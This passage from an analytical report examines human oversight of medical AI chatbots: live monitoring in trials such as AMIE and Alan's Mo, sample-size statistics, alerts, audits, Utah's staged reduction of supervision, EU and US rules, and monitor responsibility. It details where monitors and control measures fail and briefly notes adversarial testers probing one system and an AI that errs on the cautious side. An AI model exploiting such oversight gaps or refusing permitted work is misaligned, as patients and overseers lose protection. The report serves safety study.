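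In February 2026, a month before the Boston trial's results came out, Google's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) reported "strong indications of safety". It said the trial's goal had been to demonstrate safety through measures such as the number of interruptions. That goal is worrying in a safety study because it gives the team a reason to hope for a low count. But Google used the result to announce a larger randomised study with the healthcare provider Included Health, not to justify removing the monitors. A larger study with a control group is the right next step after a small trial with no stops.

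### What a clean first trial is good for

The Boston team chose a sample of 100 patients because the clinic could recruit that many and the size was comparable with earlier studies using actors, not to prove that serious errors were rare. The number of stops was one of several primary outcomes, alongside the quality of the conversations and the experience of patients and doctors. The trial also showed that patients could complete the chats and that a doctor could supervise them remotely, which researchers need to know to plan a larger trial.

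A first trial with no stops is still useful because it rules out a very bad system. If AMIE had made dangerous errors in 10% of chats and the monitors had caught only half of them, the chance of no stops would have been 0.6%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that a clean result is less informative when the feared harm is rarer. Suppose someone thinks a chatbot's failure rate is equally likely to be 5% or 2.5% of chats. By Kaur's method, 100 clean chats with a perfect monitor would shift the odds to about 13 to 1 in favour of the lower rate. If the two possible rates were 0.1% and 0.05%, the odds would shift only to 1.05 to 1. Kaur therefore argues that clean safety tests should count as substantial evidence about common harms but almost none about very rare ones.

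Earlier evidence should count as well. Winkler, Smith and Fryback criticise the rule of three for ignoring what people already know, and argue that "it is better to be candid than conservative" (*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*). Suppose AMIE had already completed 200 clean consultations with actors. If these were as informative as real chats, the bound after Boston would be about 1%. If they were only a tenth as informative, it would be about 2.5%. Full weight is hard to defend for consultations with simulated users, since Bean and colleagues found that simulated users predicted real people's results poorly. Actors may be better, but a team that counts such consultations should say how much weight it gives them and why.

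A monitor can protect patients even when the number of stops is weak evidence of whether the system is safe. A doctor who catches half of the dangerous errors halves the risk that those errors pose to patients in the trial.

### What to report beside the stops

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends two questions about any claim that a treatment caused no serious harm: how thoroughly did the investigators look, and how many patients did they follow for how long? For a monitored AI trial, a full answer would include:

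- the number of people who started an interaction, and why any of them stopped early
- the upper bound beside the zero, and the highest rate the team had decided in advance to accept
- the monitors' sensitivity, or a plain statement that nobody measured it
- every intervention, including remarks and corrections made afterwards
- the kinds of people excluded, and how common they would be in ordinary use
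- separate results for each version of the software
- any harm found at follow-up

Brodeur and colleagues reported much of this, including the unfinished chats, the three remarks, the exclusions and the change of model. They gave confidence intervals for AMIE's diagnostic accuracy but not for the zero stops, and they had no figure for the monitors' sensitivity.

Small trials can state how high the risk could be even if no adverse events occur. *Cultural Adaptation and Evaluation of the Namaste Care Program*, a protocol for a dementia care study, says in advance that if none of 15 pairs of patients and carers has an adverse event, the risk could still be as high as 20%. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a method for evaluating AI, also sets the acceptable rate before the test. In its example, a test of 20 components produced no false alarms, which gave an upper bound of 13.9%,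 and the test passed because this was below the 20% limit. Readers may think 20% is far too lenient, but they can dispute the limit because it is stated.

A trial can also add tests that a dangerous system would probably fail. Kaur considers a test that an unsafe system would fail 90% of the time and a safe one only 10%. She calculates that passing it once is as informative as about 4,400 harmless answers to ordinary prompts, if the aim is to tell whether the system causes harm in 1 or 0.5 of every 1,000 answers. An actor describing the signs of a brain haemorrhage might provide such a test. It would only cover emergencies of that kind, but the Boston trial had no real emergencies.

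## Can live monitoring grow with the system, and what can replace it?

One-to-one live monitoring needs more staff as the number of users grows. If a chatbot holds a million 20-minute chats a year and one person watches each chat, monitoring takes about 333,000 hours. At 1,600 working hours a year, that is full-time work for about 208 people.

Some chatbots are already busier than that. In a proposal included in Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the health chatbot company Doctronic counted more than 14 million chats since September 2023. At 20 minutes each, one person would have needed nearly 3,000 working years to watch them all.

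One-to-one monitoring also cancels the chatbot's main saving, because a doctor who watches a 20-minute chat could have spent that time talking to the patient. At an illustrative $100 an hour for a doctor's time, each watched chat costs about $33 in labour, compared with the $39 Doctronic charges for a video visit with a doctor. A hospital can accept this cost in a first trial, which it runs to learn about the system, but hardly in routine use.

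### Several chats per monitor

The obvious way to need fewer monitors is to give each one several chats. In Alan's trial, patients typically took 1.1 minutes to reply and Mo took 0.2 minutes, so a new message from Mo arrived about every 80 seconds. If a monitor needs 20 seconds to read and judge a message, one chat takes up a quarter of their time, three take up three-quarters, and with four the monitor starts to fall behind.

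If each monitor watched three chats at once, about 69 people could cover the million chats instead of 208. But a message that arrives while the monitor is reading another chat has to wait, and the patient may act on it before the monitor reads it. The monitor also has to keep three patients in mind, which makes it harder to add up small warning signs within each chat. If one patient has an emergency and the monitor takes over that chat, the other two chats go unwatched unless the software pauses them.

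The school tutors avoided most of these dangers by approving each draft before sending it, and the pupils paid for it by waiting.

### Reviewing the case before giving advice

Doctors can also wait until the chat is over and review the case before the patient receives any advice. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested this with a version of AMIE that could ask about symptoms and medical history but had to leave any diagnosis or treatment advice to a doctor.

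One language model conducted the interview. Another checked each reply for individual medical advice and rewrote it if necessary, up to three times. After the chat, the system wrote a clinical note and drafted a message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps. A doctor read both alongside the full transcript, edited them, and either sent the message or asked for a follow-up consultation.

Actors played each of 60 cases three times, once with AMIE, once with an early-career doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human interviewers also had to withhold advice. Experienced doctors then reviewed all the cases without knowing who had done each interview, and other doctors rated the results.

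| | AMIE | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual medical advice | 90% | 72% | 92% |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis (scored by a language model) | 82% | 53% | 63% |
| Messages the reviewing doctor accepted, with or without edits | 93% | 80% | 93% |
| Cases in which the reviewing doctor's edits improved the diagnosis | 7% | 20% | 17% |

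The last row casts doubt on the reviewing doctor as a safeguard. The doctors' edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in four of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. Raters also judged that the doctors had not edited the patient message appropriately in 43% of AMIE's cases. Vedadi and colleagues suggest several explanations. The reviewing doctors had no training in the task, and they may have had a different clinical setting in mind from the raters. AMIE's diagnoses were also already good, so there was more room for edits to make them worse.

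In their reviews, doctors still made changes that a rating of the diagnosis would not measure. They often added that a patient needed more urgent care or further tests, and they corrected details that AMIE had made up or got wrong. In one case, AMIE had missed pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely.

Review before advice protects patients against a wrong diagnosis or treatment plan, because neither can reach them without a doctor's approval. It protects them less when AMIE fails to ask a question it should have asked. AMIE covered 64% of the warning signs on the examiners' lists, more than either human group (40% and 52%), though the examiners did not expect anyone to cover them all. A reviewing doctor who spots a gap has to contact the patient again, and several doctors complained that the software gave them too few ways to do so. A patient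 with an emergency may also be waiting for a doctor to approve the reply.

A review took about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken doctors in an earlier study. If a consultation lasts 20 minutes, a review lasts 12, and a million reviews would occupy 125 doctors full time for a year. That is more people than the 69 monitors with three chats each, but the reviewing doctors also make the clinical decisions, which in Boston required a separate appointment.

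### Alerts and handovers

Cutting staff much further requires software to select which chats a person sees. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the million chats contains a dangerous error, and an automatic check flags 90% of those chats and 2% of the rest. The check would raise about 20,900 alerts, 900 of them real. Four or five people could review them all at 20 minutes per alert.

The alerts would also make the checkers' job easier, because about one alert in 23 would contain a real error, compared with one chat in 1,000, and people notice errors more reliably when they are less rare. But nobody would look at the 100 dangerous chats that the software missed. The 90% figure is invented, and a developer can only measure the real one by having people read chats that the software did not flag. If the check is itself a language model, it may miss the same kinds of errors that the chatbot makes.

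In a handover, the chatbot itself stops and passes the patient to a clinician. Legion Health's chatbot renews psychiatric prescriptions in Utah. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, it must hand over any patient who shows signs of suicidal thinking, mania or severe side effects, who is pregnant, or who asks for a human. In India, a chatbot for community health workers sends the questions it cannot answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply.

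A handover is the safest response to a known danger, because the chatbot gives no advice. But it works only if the chatbot asks the right question and the patient knows the answer, so a woman who does not yet know she is pregnant will pass the check. Nothing prompts a handover when the chatbot has misunderstood the case. Handovers also take staff time, so a company may be tempted to set a high threshold for them. Utah's office says it tries to remove that temptation by writing agreements under which a company gains nothing from handing over fewer patients.

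Pharmacists provide another check in Utah. They can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a doctor at the company. They might notice a wrong dose, but they never see the conversation, so they can't tell whether the chatbot skipped a question.

Included Health (2026) tested its own AI assistant, which sorted questions as standard, high-risk or emergency, and staff reviewed every clinical interaction daily. Half of the company's patients had access to the assistant for seven weeks. Unnecessary handovers for standard questions fell by 65%, and the company reports that safety remained high, though its announcement gives no error rate. A daily review may come too late to help the patient, but it can show whether the assistant is misclassifying emergencies.

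### Auditing a random sample

Rereading a random sample of finished chats is the cheapest substitute. Such audits work well for common faults: if 5% of chats are faulty, a sample of 100 will almost certainly (99.4%) include at least one. For a fault in 1 of 1,000 chats, the chance is only

1 − 0.999^100 = 9.5%

The auditor also has to recognise the fault. The last column assumes that they recognise half of the faults they read:

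| Chats in the sample | Chance that it includes a fault | Chance that the auditor finds one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 5% |
| 500 | 39% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 78% |

Even with a perfect auditor, a team that checked 100 chats a month would have a 30% chance of going a year without seeing the fault. A service that handled a million chats in that year would have had about 1,000 faulty ones.

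Doctronic's agreement requires doctors to check 5% to 10% of renewals each month after closer review ends. A percentage audit is least likely to catch a rare fault when the service is small. With 1,000 renewals a month, a 10% audit covers 100 of them and has a 9.5% chance of including a 1-in-1,000 fault. With 30,000 renewals, it covers 3,000 and the chance is 95%. The weakest audits could come just after doctors stop checking every case. Requiring a minimum number of audited cases per month would prevent this.

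Audits cannot protect the patients whose chats they cover, because those chats are over. But audits include chats that no alert flagged and no chatbot handed over, so they can show what the other checks miss.

### Withdrawing monitors in stages

A developer can expand a service by letting in more users or by reducing supervision. Alan did only the first when it opened Mo to employees, then to a small group of members, and then to half of all members, over four months ending in October 2024. The doctors who supervised the small group had special training and were helping to develop Mo. At the last stage, all of the service's general practitioners took over after being trained, and they still had to review every message. Lizée and colleagues do not give figures for the milestones that Mo had to reach before each step.

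Utah's pilots reduce supervision as the number of patients grows. The state's AI office can suspend certain rules for up to a year at a time so a company can test a product under supervision. Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for common long-term conditions, and Legion's renews psychiatric ones. Nolla Health's AI issues new prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that a physician approves every Nolla prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

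| | Doctor approves each case beforehand | Doctor reviews each case afterwards | Later checks | Agreement between AI and doctors needed to advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients (since changed) | Next 1,000 | 5–10% a month | Measured, but no figure set |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 | Monthly random sample | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Nolla | First 100 patients | Up to the 500th | Weekly sample | At least 95% |

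Accounts of these schemes differ. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the source of Nolla's 95%, describes a stricter plan for such pilots. Two independent physicians must approve every prescription at first, and a company can apply to move on only after hundreds of cases in which the AI never ignored a rule that should have stopped it. Later audits are monthly and cover at least 10% of cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will sample 10% of cases in the second phase, but the agreement requires doctors to review all 1,000.

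Doctronic advanced more slowly than one might expect from the numbers. After about three months, doctors were still approving every renewal, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's progress page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and the disagreements between the AI and the doctors carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers who deliberately tried to mislead the system had found possible weaknesses. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot benefited patients.

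In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The state refused because a doctor was still reviewing every decision, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). That is a good answer for the first phase, but it does not cover the later ones. Public Citizen objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review in designs like this becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

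There is also a financial incentive to reduce review. Nolla's service starts at $4.99 a month, which pays for about three minutes of a doctor's time at the $100 an hour assumed above. The company could hardly afford to have a doctor approve every prescription indefinitely.

### What would justify each step?

Utah's main test is how often the doctors agree with the AI. The American College of Physicians argued in a joint letter to the licensing board's chair that agreement rates alone do not show that a tool is safe to use independently.

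This objection has a good statistical basis. Suppose an AI makes the wrong decision in 5% of cases, and the reviewing doctor notices a third of these errors, as Biro's doctors did with drafted replies. If the doctor never objects to a correct decision, the two will disagree in about 1.7% of cases and agree in the other 98.3%, so the AI will pass Legion's first test. With a less attentive doctor, the agreement rate would be even higher.

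Doctors could avoid much of this problem by recording their own decision before they see the AI's. The companies could also test the doctors with planted errors.

An agreement rate also gives every disagreement the same weight. Refusing a harmless renewal causes inconvenience, but renewing a dangerous combination of medicines can put someone in hospital. Doctronic therefore grades each disagreement by risk, and early data from the State of Utah suggest that its AI tends to be too cautious. The doctors agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. Agreement between doctors is a fairer standard than perfect agreement, since some renewals are a matter of judgement.

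The number of cases limits what even a perfect reviewer could show. By the rule of three, if 100 patients are seen without a serious error, the true rate could still be up to 3%. With no serious errors, that limit falls to 1.2% after 250 patients, 0.6% after 500 and 0.24% after 1,250. Whether such limits are low enough depends on the harm an error could do. Nolla's AI can prescribe only acne treatments that patients put on their skin, and it must turn away children, pregnant patients and people with severe acne. A mistake will usually mean irritated skin or a treatment that doesn't work.

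Doctronic's list was riskier and much longer. It had 192 entries, including two blood thinners, so 250 renewals would have averaged little more than one per medicine. Doctronic might have reached 250 mostly with blood pressure tablets and then renewed blood thinners without prior approval. The state later changed the rule to require 250 renewals for each group of medicines. If the groups are the nine classes on the original list, doctors will have to approve at least 2,250 renewals before Doctronic can renew medicines in every group without prior approval.

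The state also took two medicines off the list, including flecainide, a heart drug that proved harmful in the CAST trial. Doctors still prescribe it for some people, but it is among the worst choices for learning from mistakes.

Evidence from one task should not count for much in another. Before the pilot, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent care visits in which its AI and the doctors chose the same treatment plan in 99.2% of cases. But those visits were for new complaints, and the main danger in the renewals the pilot handled is that the patient's health has changed since the last prescription.

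Each reduction in supervision also needs its own kind of evidence. When doctors stop approving cases beforehand and review them afterwards, the evidence should show how much harm an error can do before the review. An acne cream is unlikely to do much in a week, but a wrong dose of a blood thinner might. When doctors then review only a sample of cases, they will never see most errors, so the company should know how many its alerts and handovers catch. The best time to measure this is during the period of full review, when doctors still read the cases that the software let through.

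### When should supervision increase again?

Most of these schemes explain how to reduce supervision much more clearly than how to restore it. Utah's office can change or end Doctronic's pilot at any time, but the agreement has no rule that returns the AI to full review if its performance worsens. Missing a benchmark generally prevents a Utah company from advancing, but that does not help once the company has reached the last stage.

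The rules for Nolla's type of pilot are better, and it is the only one of these schemes with a published rule for restoring closer human review. The company must report any severe adverse event, critical system failure or data breach to the state within 24 hours. The AI then stops working independently, and doctors go back to reviewing every case.

This rule applies only after somebody has been harmed or the system has failed visibly. An audit could give an earlier warning. Suppose doctors check 100 cases a month and return to full review if they find three or more serious faults. If the true fault rate is an acceptable 0.5%, the audit would trigger full review by mistake in about 1.4% of months, which gives a 16% chance of at least one false alarm over a year. If the rate has risen to 3%, the audit would have a 58% chance of catching the change in the first month and an 82% chance of catching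 it by the end of the second.

Full review should also resume for a while after a major software update. Doctronic promises regular updates to its clinical guidelines and safety settings in its proposal, but its review phases are based on the number of patients since the pilot's launch and do not restart.

### The Google and Included Health study

Google's randomised study with Included Health could provide much better evidence about how much supervision a chatbot needs. According to Schaekermann and Chen, it will recruit patients across the United States and compare Google's AI with ordinary virtual care. In February 2026, the study still needed ethics board approval.

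The announcement does not explain how anyone will supervise the AI's conversations. It mentions both the Boston trial and the study of review before advice, but does not commit the new trial to either method of supervision. Included Health's daily reviews were for its own assistant, so they do not show what the Google study will do.

A trial in which doctors watch every chat will reveal little about how the AI performs alone. The researchers could learn more by also randomising the supervision, for example by assigning some patients a live monitor and others a review before they receive advice. The difference in outcomes would then show what the live monitor adds. Serious harm is rare, so even a large trial might detect only differences in smaller errors.

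### Oversight after launch

Supervision is often harder to trace after a trial ends. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal arrangement for doctors to keep overseeing the system after launch.

Yesil concludes that oversight "vanishes" when the software goes live. The review behind this claim does not quite show that, because a hospital may supervise a system without describing that supervision in a research paper. Yesil does not name the review, so the claim is hard to check. But an arrangement that nobody has written down is easy to drop when staff are short, and oversight is still needed after the trial because patients, medical guidelines and the software all change.

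*The AI 'kill switch' is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Parkview Health and some other US health systems now decide before launch how they would switch an AI tool off. An off-switch extends stopping authority from a single chat to the whole system and works at any scale, but it does not detect problems. Someone still has to notice them through an alert, an audit or a complaint, and must have permission to act.

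The hospital also needs a plan for the patients. A service with a million chats a year handles about 2,700 a day. If it has replaced 208 monitors with five people who check alerts, it cannot go back to watching every chat at short notice. It would have to turn most patients away or send them to clinics that may have no room. Tesla and Waymo can take a car off the road and leave its passengers to find another ride, but a patient with chest pain may have nowhere else to ask. A service that plans to restore full review after a serious fault therefore has to keep enough clinicians on call or limit its chats to the number its available clinicians could review.

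## What do the rules require, and who answers for a missed error?

The EU's AI Act and the general US rules on medical research and devices do not require a live monitor in a chatbot trial. They make someone responsible for participants' safety and let the researchers propose how to protect them. Road rules for testing self-driving cars are stricter. California has long required companies without a driverless permit to keep a test driver in the car to watch the system and be able to take over at once.

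### What the AI Act requires of overseers

Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems. These include AI used for purposes listed in the Act, such as ranking job applicants, and AI in regulated products that an outside body must assess before sale. A chatbot that diagnoses patients would usually belong to the second group, as a medical device.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, which the 2026 amendments left unchanged, requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output and override or reverse that output. They must also be able to halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar.

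The Act gives overseers stopping authority but doesn't oblige anyone to watch each interaction. Developers need to provide such abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a hospital could argue that a few people responding to alerts are enough. The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration and border control.

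The phrase "safe state" needs interpretation in a chat. A patient who has just mentioned suicide is not safe if the chatbot simply goes silent, so a stop would have to include a handover to a person.

The overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act divides responsibility for this bias unevenly between developers and the organisations using their systems, and pays too little attention to how design and working conditions cause it. It also predicts that the awareness duty will be hard to enforce. A regulator can check whether a doctor attended a course, but Qazi's first trial suggests that a course offers limited protection. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, objects that Article 14 doesn't address people's tendency to check systems less when the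 systems are accurate.

The organisation using the system has its own duty under the European Commission's *Article 26* to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act sets no limit on how many chats one person may oversee.

### When the EU rules apply

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules and widened the rules on testing. The dates now differ by provision:

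| Provision | Subject | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 14 and 26, listed uses | Oversight of systems in use | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, regulated products | Oversight of systems in use | 2 August 2028 |
| Articles 60 and 61 | Testing in real-world conditions, and consent | 2 August 2026 |

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, which give companies a recognised way to show that they comply. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of the standards planned for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

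If a system is already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply, they will generally cover it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. (Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 in any case.) A chatbot company therefore has a reason to launch before the deadline and to describe later updates as minor.

For now, the Act places more requirements on testing a high-risk system than on selling one. It exempts research and development before a product's release, but according to the copy kept by ETO, a US technology policy project, this exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. However, the 2026 law also postponed the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so it is somewhat unclear how firmly an authority could apply the testing conditions before December 2027.

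### Testing on the public under Articles 60 and 61

Article 60 originally covered only the listed uses. The 2026 law extended it to products such as medical devices, whose own rules on clinical studies continue to apply. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60 Testing of High-Risk AI Systems in Real World Conditions* gives the conditions for a test, which include these:

- A national authority must approve the testing plan. If it doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules that out.
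- The developer, and any organisation testing the system with it, must oversee the test effectively through qualified people with the capacity, training and authority for the task.
- People must be able to reverse and disregard the system's outputs effectively.
- The test may last six months, with one possible extension of another six.

None of this specifies live monitoring, but the condition about reversing outputs makes the monitor's timing legally important. Correcting advice after a patient has read it does not undo a dose the patient has already taken. A trial that reviews messages after sending them would have to show that its reviewers usually correct errors before patients act on them.

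The time limit restricts how much evidence a test can gather. The Boston trial took about seven months, so it would have needed the extension. At its pace, a full year would produce about 170 chats. Even if a perfect monitor stopped none of them, the true rate of dangerous errors could be as high as 1.8%. A developer who wanted a tighter bound would have to recruit at several clinics.

Participants must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Holistic AI's *Article 61* lists what they must be told beforehand, including the purpose and conditions of the test and how to ask for an output to be reversed or disregarded. These conditions presumably include whether a person is watching. The list does not clearly require researchers to disclose how many errors that person is likely to catch, which a patient would need to know to judge how much protection the monitor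 offers.

After a serious incident, the developer must notify the authority and immediately reduce the danger. If it doesn't reduce the danger, it must suspend or end the test. An incident counts as serious only if it leads to serious harm or certain other grave consequences, so the test can continue if a monitor misses dangerous advice but the patient ignores it. Under the stricter Daejeon protocol, a serious miss suspends the trial even if nobody was harmed.

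A new Article 60a covers tests of self-driving cars and lets each member state decide whether to allow them. A state that does must apply most of Article 60's conditions, including qualified oversight, but not the one about reversing outputs. That omission makes sense because a collision can't be reversed, and for the same reason a safety driver's intervention is useful only if it comes in time.

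### What US ethics boards and device rules require

In the United States, an ethics board must approve federally funded research on people and most clinical studies of products that the FDA regulates. The board checks that researchers have minimised the risks, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits, and that participants will give informed consent. Where appropriate, the study plan must also provide for monitoring the collected data to keep participants safe. A monthly data review could meet this requirement, even if nobody monitors the chats live.

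A board can still insist on a live monitor, because it can demand changes before approving a study. It can also observe the research or have a third party observe it, and it can suspend a study that causes unexpected serious harm. But if a company tests a chatbot without federal money and the product is not a medical device, federal law may not require an ethics review.

If the chatbot is a device, the FDA's rules for experimental devices normally apply. A study with significant risk needs approval from both the ethics board and the FDA, and may start 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency objects. Lower-risk studies need only the ethics board's approval and some basic safeguards. Some diagnostic tests are exempt if an established method confirms each diagnosis, which gives developers a reason to schedule a doctor's appointment after the chat.

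The device rules require a "monitor", but there the word refers to someone the sponsor chooses to oversee the study's progress, typically by visiting clinics and checking records. The monitor may be the sponsor's employee and doesn't have to see any patient use the device. A company could therefore truthfully report that its chatbot study had a trained monitor even if nobody read a conversation until the following month.

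The deadlines also suit slower products. A sponsor who finds that an unexpected effect poses an unreasonable risk must stop the affected part of the study as soon as possible, and no later than 15 working days after first learning of the effect. In that time, a service with a million chats a year would handle nearly 60,000 more.

The closest US precedent for a live monitor in medical research is a 2011 Department of Defense instruction, which required an independent research monitor for studies with more than minimal risk. The monitor had to have relevant expertise and could remove a participant or stop the whole study until the ethics board had assessed the problem. The instruction did not require the monitor to watch every session, but it gave stopping authority to an independent person, which none of the main chatbot trials did.

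### The moral crumple zone

When a monitor misses an error, the person closest to the harm is easy to identify. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame tends to fall on that person, even if they had little control over the system. She compared the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

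One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and a crew with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude suddenly had to make sense of conflicting information. The pilots made serious mistakes, but the automation had helped create the situation they were in.

The Uber crash in Tempe looks like a clear example of a human monitor answering for a missed error. In March 2019, an Arizona county prosecutor said there was no basis for criminal charges against the company, without fully explaining why. A grand jury indicted the safety driver for negligent homicide in 2020. Her lawyers said she was listening to a television show, not watching it, and was looking at work messages on another phone. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.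 No one else faced criminal charges.

Elish's idea of limited control fits this case less well, because the driver could stop the car at any moment and would probably have had time to do so if she had been watching the road. Holding her partly responsible was reasonable. But Uber had left her to work alone with little supervision, and it could have made such crashes less likely on every trip.

Uber still faced some consequences. It settled with members of the victim's family, Arizona suspended its testing, and it later sold its self-driving division. Criminal liability is also harder to establish for a company than for a person who was looking down. Arizona law allows it for conduct that senior managers recklessly tolerated, and Uber knew that some of its drivers broke the phone policy. But it had disciplined those it caught, which would have helped its defence. Elish's concept describes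 how criminal blame was assigned, but it doesn't prove that a case against Uber would have succeeded.

A chat monitor could end up in a purer version of the crumple zone. In the earlier example with harm in 1 of 1,000 conversations, a monitor following the best possible policy still missed seven harmful conversations out of ten. Each miss would look like negligence to someone who read the transcript after the patient had come to harm. A fair review would need to find out why the error got through:

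| Why the monitor didn't stop the error | Who could have prevented this |
|---|---|
| The monitor was not reading | The monitor, and whoever set the shifts and attention checks |
| The monitor was busy with another chat | Whoever set the workload |
| The screen didn't show the patient's medication | Whoever designed the screen or the protocol |
| The warning signs were too weak to justify a stop under the written threshold | Whoever chose the threshold |
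| The monitor wanted to stop but had to ask first | Whoever withheld the authority |

Only the first row describes a failure by the monitor, and even there the responsibility is shared.

Article 60 of the AI Act makes the developer liable, under the applicable EU and national law, for damage caused during a real-world test. An injured patient can therefore claim compensation from the developer, but the article doesn't protect a doctor from prosecution or from losing their licence.

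### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, goes further than Elish. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they rely on people to catch algorithms' errors, which the evidence suggests people cannot do reliably. He also found that the policies make it easier to adopt flawed systems, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the human in charge.

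*State v. Loomis* (2016) illustrates the second fault. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial score of a defendant's risk of reoffending as long as the score did not determine the sentence. The judge's discretion was supposed to make the score acceptable, but the defendant could not examine how the company calculated it, and nobody had to show that judges could recognise a bad score.

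People outside government make the same assumption. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a speaker who complains that too many people treat oversight as "a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once a human is checking it.

Instead of relying on this assumption, Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

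Green's argument applies less directly to a first trial than to routine use. The Boston doctors watched one patient at a time so that researchers could learn whether a larger study was justified. His criticism is much stronger when a company uses such a trial to support a wide release in which one employee nominally oversees thousands of chats.

### Making the duty real

Defenders of human oversight can reply that the failures of bad arrangements don't discredit well-designed ones, because a competent monitor can carry out the duty if the protocol names who can stop the system, requires that person to be trained, limits their workload and has their decisions recorded.

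Companies often fall short of this. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that teams asked to document their oversight tend to point to an organisational chart, which shows who reports to whom but not whether the overseer has time to read anything. For a chatbot trial, a useful record would state how many chats one monitor may have open at once, who takes over during breaks, and who may restart the system after a stop.

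Logged decisions help to settle responsibility later, but they can also worsen the crumple zone problem. Suppose one of Alan's doctors had rated a message as good and the patient then came to harm. The log would identify the doctor, but it would record only the doctor's part in the error unless it also showed how many other chats were open and what information was on the screen.

These measures address Elish's concern better than Green's. They make it fairer to hold a monitor responsible, but a well-trained doctor with a reasonable workload and clear authority may still miss most errors. Meeting Green's demand for evidence requires a test. For example, a protocol could admit only monitors who catch at least 16 of 20 planted errors in practice chats. Someone who catches 90% of such errors would pass about 96% of the time, and someone who catches half would pass less than 1% of the time. If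 too few candidates passed, the researchers would have to change the task or stop counting the monitor as a safeguard.

### How independent should a monitor be?

The people who oversee a trial have usually been more independent than the people who watch its participants. A clinical safety board excludes anyone with a continuing financial stake in the sponsor. A US ethics board must have at least one member from outside the institution, and members with a conflicting interest can't review the study. By contrast, AMIE's monitors worked for the hospital that partnered with Google on the trial, and Mo's monitors worked in the medical service of the company that had built Mo.

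The AI Act does little to change this. Article 60 assigns oversight of a test to the developer and its partners, who have the most to gain from a good result. National authorities provide the independent check. They can inspect a test without warning but will not be present for most conversations.

A stake in the result doesn't always make a monitor lenient. Mo might have relieved Alan's doctors of tedious work, or it might have threatened their jobs and given them a reason to find fault with it. The Boston doctors also had a professional duty to protect the patients, and a doctor who let a dangerous chat continue would have risked far more than the hospital's relationship with Google. Neither trial reports signs that loyalty affected a decision, but neither was designed to detect such an effect.

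Someone other than the developer should appoint and pay an independent monitor, whose pay and future work should not depend on how often they stop the system. The monitor would need to be able to report dangerous chats directly to the ethics board or safety board, rather than through the team hoping to publish a clean result. They would also need access to the patient's record, practice with the chatbot and a licence to give medical advice where the patient is. An outside doctor without these would be less useful than a hospital doctor who had them.

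Dividing the work may be more practical for a small trial. A hospital doctor could watch the chats with full stopping authority, while an outside clinician read the transcripts afterward and decided which interventions counted as safety stops. Reading all 100 Boston transcripts would have taken about 33 hours at 20 minutes each. The software should send the clinician every transcript directly, including those of unfinished chats, because a developer who chose which ones to send would still control what the clinician could find.
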